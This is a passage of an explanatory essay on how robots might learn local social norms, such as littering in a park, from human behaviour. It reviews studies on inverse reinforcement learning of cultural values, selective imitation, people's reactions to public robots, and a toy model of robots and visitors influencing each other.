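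Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to train one agent on each group's first round. The agent that learned from Latino participants valued sharing more highly relative to cooking, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

They also tried the learned values in a different task. An agent with a regular income and unpredictable expenses could give money to a poorer agent, one unit at a time. Having money itself was worth 1 to the giver. The poorer agent having money was worth 0.27 to the giver trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the one trained on white participants. Running out of money carried a further penalty of 1.

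A giver with no money therefore loses 2 in total. If a gift would keep the other agent from running out of money for one more step, the first giver gains from making it as long as the gift raises its own chance of running out for a step by less than 0.27 / 2, or 13.5 percentage points. For the second giver, the limit is 4 points. The first giver did donate more often in the simulations.

### What the cooking game shows about culture

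The experiment shows that inverse reinforcement learning can detect a modest difference between two sets of recordings, but it is weaker evidence that the agents learned a culture's values. The researchers had already sorted the recordings by group, so the agents never had to work out whose behaviour to learn from. They also didn't ask participants what they thought others expected of them, so the agents may have learned a preference for sharing rather than a norm.

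Part of what looks like a cultural difference between the agents may be a difference between men and women. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the white ones, and men shared more than women. The gender effect was twice the size of the difference between the groups. Latino participants still shared significantly more when the researchers controlled for gender, but the agents learned from the recordings without that correction.

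How much people shared also changed quickly. In the second round, the program helped half of the participants, chosen at random. These participants roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, while the others' sharing hardly changed. So a minute of help was enough to change the behaviour that the agents had treated as a group's value. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and point out that the groups might have differed less if sharing had cost participants real money.

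Another limitation is that no people played the donation task. The researchers themselves decided that money should take the place of onions, so the result shows what the learned numbers imply, but not whether the two groups would donate differently. Values may not carry over fully from one task to another. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

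### Copying people with similar goals

Outside an experiment, nobody sorts the demonstrators in advance. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested whether people prefer to copy those whose goals seem similar to their own. In an online game, 150 UK adults moved across a grid to collect coloured gems. Each participant had one of two reward functions, which set how many points each colour was worth.

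Participants first watched two simulated players, one whose reward function matched their own and one whose reward function differed. The researchers then withheld some information to give participants a reason to copy someone.

| What participants didn't know | Followed the player with their own reward function |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 88% in both levels |
| What some new gems were worth | 69%, then 76% |
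| What some new gems were worth, with two unfamiliar players to copy | 67%, then 53% |

In the last condition, participants had seen only that each unfamiliar player chose the same gems as one of the earlier players. They had to reason that someone who agreed with a like-minded player would probably agree with them too. Two thirds followed the right player at first, but the final figure was 53%, no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't yet tried.

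The evidence is clearest for the simplest condition. Afterwards, 53 participants mentioned choosing at random, and only 16 of the 78 in the last condition described the reasoning that condition was meant to test. Participants may also have thought one player was more skilled, although they had been told both were equally capable.

Copying like-minded people makes sense for matters of taste. A diner in a foreign country can order what a friend with similar tastes is having. In the park, a robot whose goal is clean grass would copy the 30 visitors who pick up litter, but one whose only goal is to cross the park quickly would copy the other 70. Whom the robot copies therefore depends on the goals that engineers have already given it.

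Copying only people who share the robot's goal is also a poor way to learn norms, because norms often protect people from others with different goals. Suppose the visitors who care most about litter trample the flower beds to reach it, while those who don't care stay on the path. A robot that copied only the visitors who shared its goal of removing litter would learn to trample the flowers.

### Why a robot should learn local norms

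One reason for a robot to learn from everybody who uses the park is that they have to live with it, and it isn't obvious why a distant company should decide how they use their park. Another is that many norms work only if people in the same place follow the same one. A universal rule about litter would fail in the park where visitors leave bottles out for the man who lives on the deposits. Oliveira and colleagues similarly object to one-size-fits-all AI because behaviour acceptable in one culture may be unacceptable in another.

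People may also be more willing to accept a robot that behaves as they expect. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes a study of two wheeled rubbish bins in a New York plaza, where people often left rubbish on the tables. Hidden operators steered the bins and tried to make them behave in socially appropriate ways, for instance by not accelerating towards anyone nearby. The researchers analysed 274 encounters and interviewed 65 people or groups.

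Some people found the robots cute and thanked them, but people also wanted to know who had put them there and who would see the video from their cameras. Fourteen people raised concerns about privacy. One man asked passers-by who was responsible, then pulled a robot to the ground. A robot could learn how close to come to a table by watching people, but it would be much harder for it to learn whether they accept the organisation that sent it.

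### Why local norms need a filter

Some local norms are worse than littering. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could learn prejudice from a community where it is common, as children do from watching adults. If the park's regulars made room on the benches for some visitors but not others, a robot that learned where to direct people by watching the regulars would help keep the others out.

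They reply that engineers can add filters. One would monitor what the machine learns from, and another would stop it from acting in discriminatory or illegal ways. These filters could prevent a good deal of harm, but they must be based on a standard other than observed behaviour, because what people do doesn't determine what they ought to do.

The more the filter blocks, the more it puts the distant company back in charge, which defenders of local norms might object to. A ban on discrimination still leaves visitors free to decide where bottles go and which side of the path to cycle on. The law is also a more legitimate source for such a ban than a company's preferences, at least where residents have a say in making the law, although laws can be unjust too.

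The robot may also misjudge the local norms because the people it sees aren't a fair sample. Suppose the 70 visitors who leave litter stay for 20 minutes each, and the 30 who pick it up stay for two hours. If the robot observes people at random moments, 72% of the people it sees will be from the tidy group. Engineers can correct for this by giving less weight to visitors who stay longer. They can't do the same for people who stay away entirely, perhaps because the regulars or the robot's camera make them uncomfortable.

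People may behave differently when they notice the camera. Suppose 30 of 100 visitors always pick up litter, and half of the other 70 do so only when the robot is near. The robot will see 65 visitors picking up litter and overestimate how tidy people usually are. But the change in behaviour could help it learn what people approve of. If visitors pick up more litter when they notice the robot, they probably believe that someone would disapprove if they didn't. The robot still has to consider whether they are thinking of the other visitors or only of its owner.

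### What people learn from robots

Visitors also watch the robot, but they may not follow its example as they would a person's. In the car-park experiments, seeing a person pick up a bag greatly reduced littering. Maeda, Brščić and Kanda (2021), in *Influencing Moral Behavior Through Mere Observation of Robot Work*, tested whether a robot has a similar effect, using a survey based on videos of a robot or a person picking up rubbish and throwing it away. Watching the person made people less willing to litter, but watching the robot did not. People also seemed to feel less guilty about littering after watching the robot than after watching the person.

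One possible explanation is that the woman with the crisp packet gives up some of her time, which suggests that she thinks the grass should be clean. The robot's act shows only that somebody built it to collect litter. However, the survey measured what people said they would do, and they might behave differently in a real park.

Robots can still affect what people believe about norms. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024), Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues showed 210 adults in the United States videos of a city in 2050. Each participant saw robots helping people, people helping robots, or people helping each other. The helpers warned of an oncoming car, reported a closed road or picked up misplaced rubbish. Participants rated such help on a scale from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required), and later rated their own obligation to help.

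| What participants watched | Helpers should do this: before | Helpers should do this: after | "I should help a robot" | "I should help a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 2.58 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 3.19 | 4.72 | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 4.01 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 4.49 |

Participants who watched people help robots came to believe more strongly that people should do so, but rated their own obligation to help at only 2.23. Those who watched robots help people felt nearly as obliged to help a robot as to help a person. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, the feeling that people owe help to robots that give it.

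The changes in belief are less certain than the differences in obligation. Every group saw somebody help and answered the same questions twice, so some of the increase may have come from answering a second time. The researchers also measured only what participants said and didn't check whether the effect lasted.

Research on whether people go along with robots' opinions is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one experiment that found significant conformity and another that did not. In a third, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. A litter robot in a park might therefore influence children more than it influences their parents.

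### When people and robots learn from each other

Once a robot is in the park, its behaviour and the visitors' behaviour can each change the other. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) represents this with two policies. In simplified form, they are

$$a_R^t = \pi_R(s^{0:t}, a_R^{0:t-1}, a_H^{0:t-1}) \qquad a_H^t = \pi_H(s^{0:t}, a_R^{0:t-1}, a_H^{0:t-1})$$

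where *R* stands for the robot and *H* for the human. Each chooses its action at time *t* in light of every state so far and everything that both have done.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let *x* be the share of visitors who pick up litter, starting at 0.3, and *r* the share of litter that the robot picks up. The robot relearns from the visitors every week. If visitors treat the robot as an example, *x* moves a fifth of the way towards *r* each week. If they leave the work to the robot, *x* falls by a fraction 0.1*r* of its current value each week. The table shows *x* after ten weeks.

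| How the robot learns | Visitors follow its example | Visitors leave the work to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies visitors in proportion | 30% | 23% |
| Copies the majority | 3% | 30% |
| Copies only those who pick up litter | 92% | 10% |

The robot that picks up everything has the best effect on visitors in one case and the worst in the other. In the second case, the grass stays clean while the robot works, but if it breaks down, only one visitor in ten will pick up litter.

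It isn't clear which response is more realistic. Maeda and colleagues' results count against the first, at least for people watching a video. The lower guilt fits the second, but they did not find that watching a robot made people more willing to litter than before. In New York, one person told Bu and colleagues that the robots were a reminder that everyone was working together to keep the place clean, while another asked how much lazier people could get.

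The engineers' choice of reward also matters. *A Unified Framework* calls a robot influential if it earns a higher reward than it did with its initial policy and people behave differently as a result. This definition covers both harmful and helpful influence. A robot rewarded for every packet it bins would do better if visitors dropped more of them, whereas one rewarded for clean grass would do better if they dropped fewer.

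People and robots influence each other, which also makes the robot's evidence harder to interpret. If ten park visitors pick up litter because they saw the robot do it, their actions aren't ten independent signs of a norm. Engineers could keep recordings from before the robot arrived, or compare the park with a similar one that has no robot.

Such effects can begin within minutes. In the New York plaza, a woman who had already used one of the bins saw a girl puzzling over it. The woman asked the bin whether she could put her rubbish in, took its movement towards her as a yes, and thanked it afterwards. Bu and colleagues interpret this as a demonstration for the girl. A robot that learned from the recording might infer that people here ask a bin's permission before using it.
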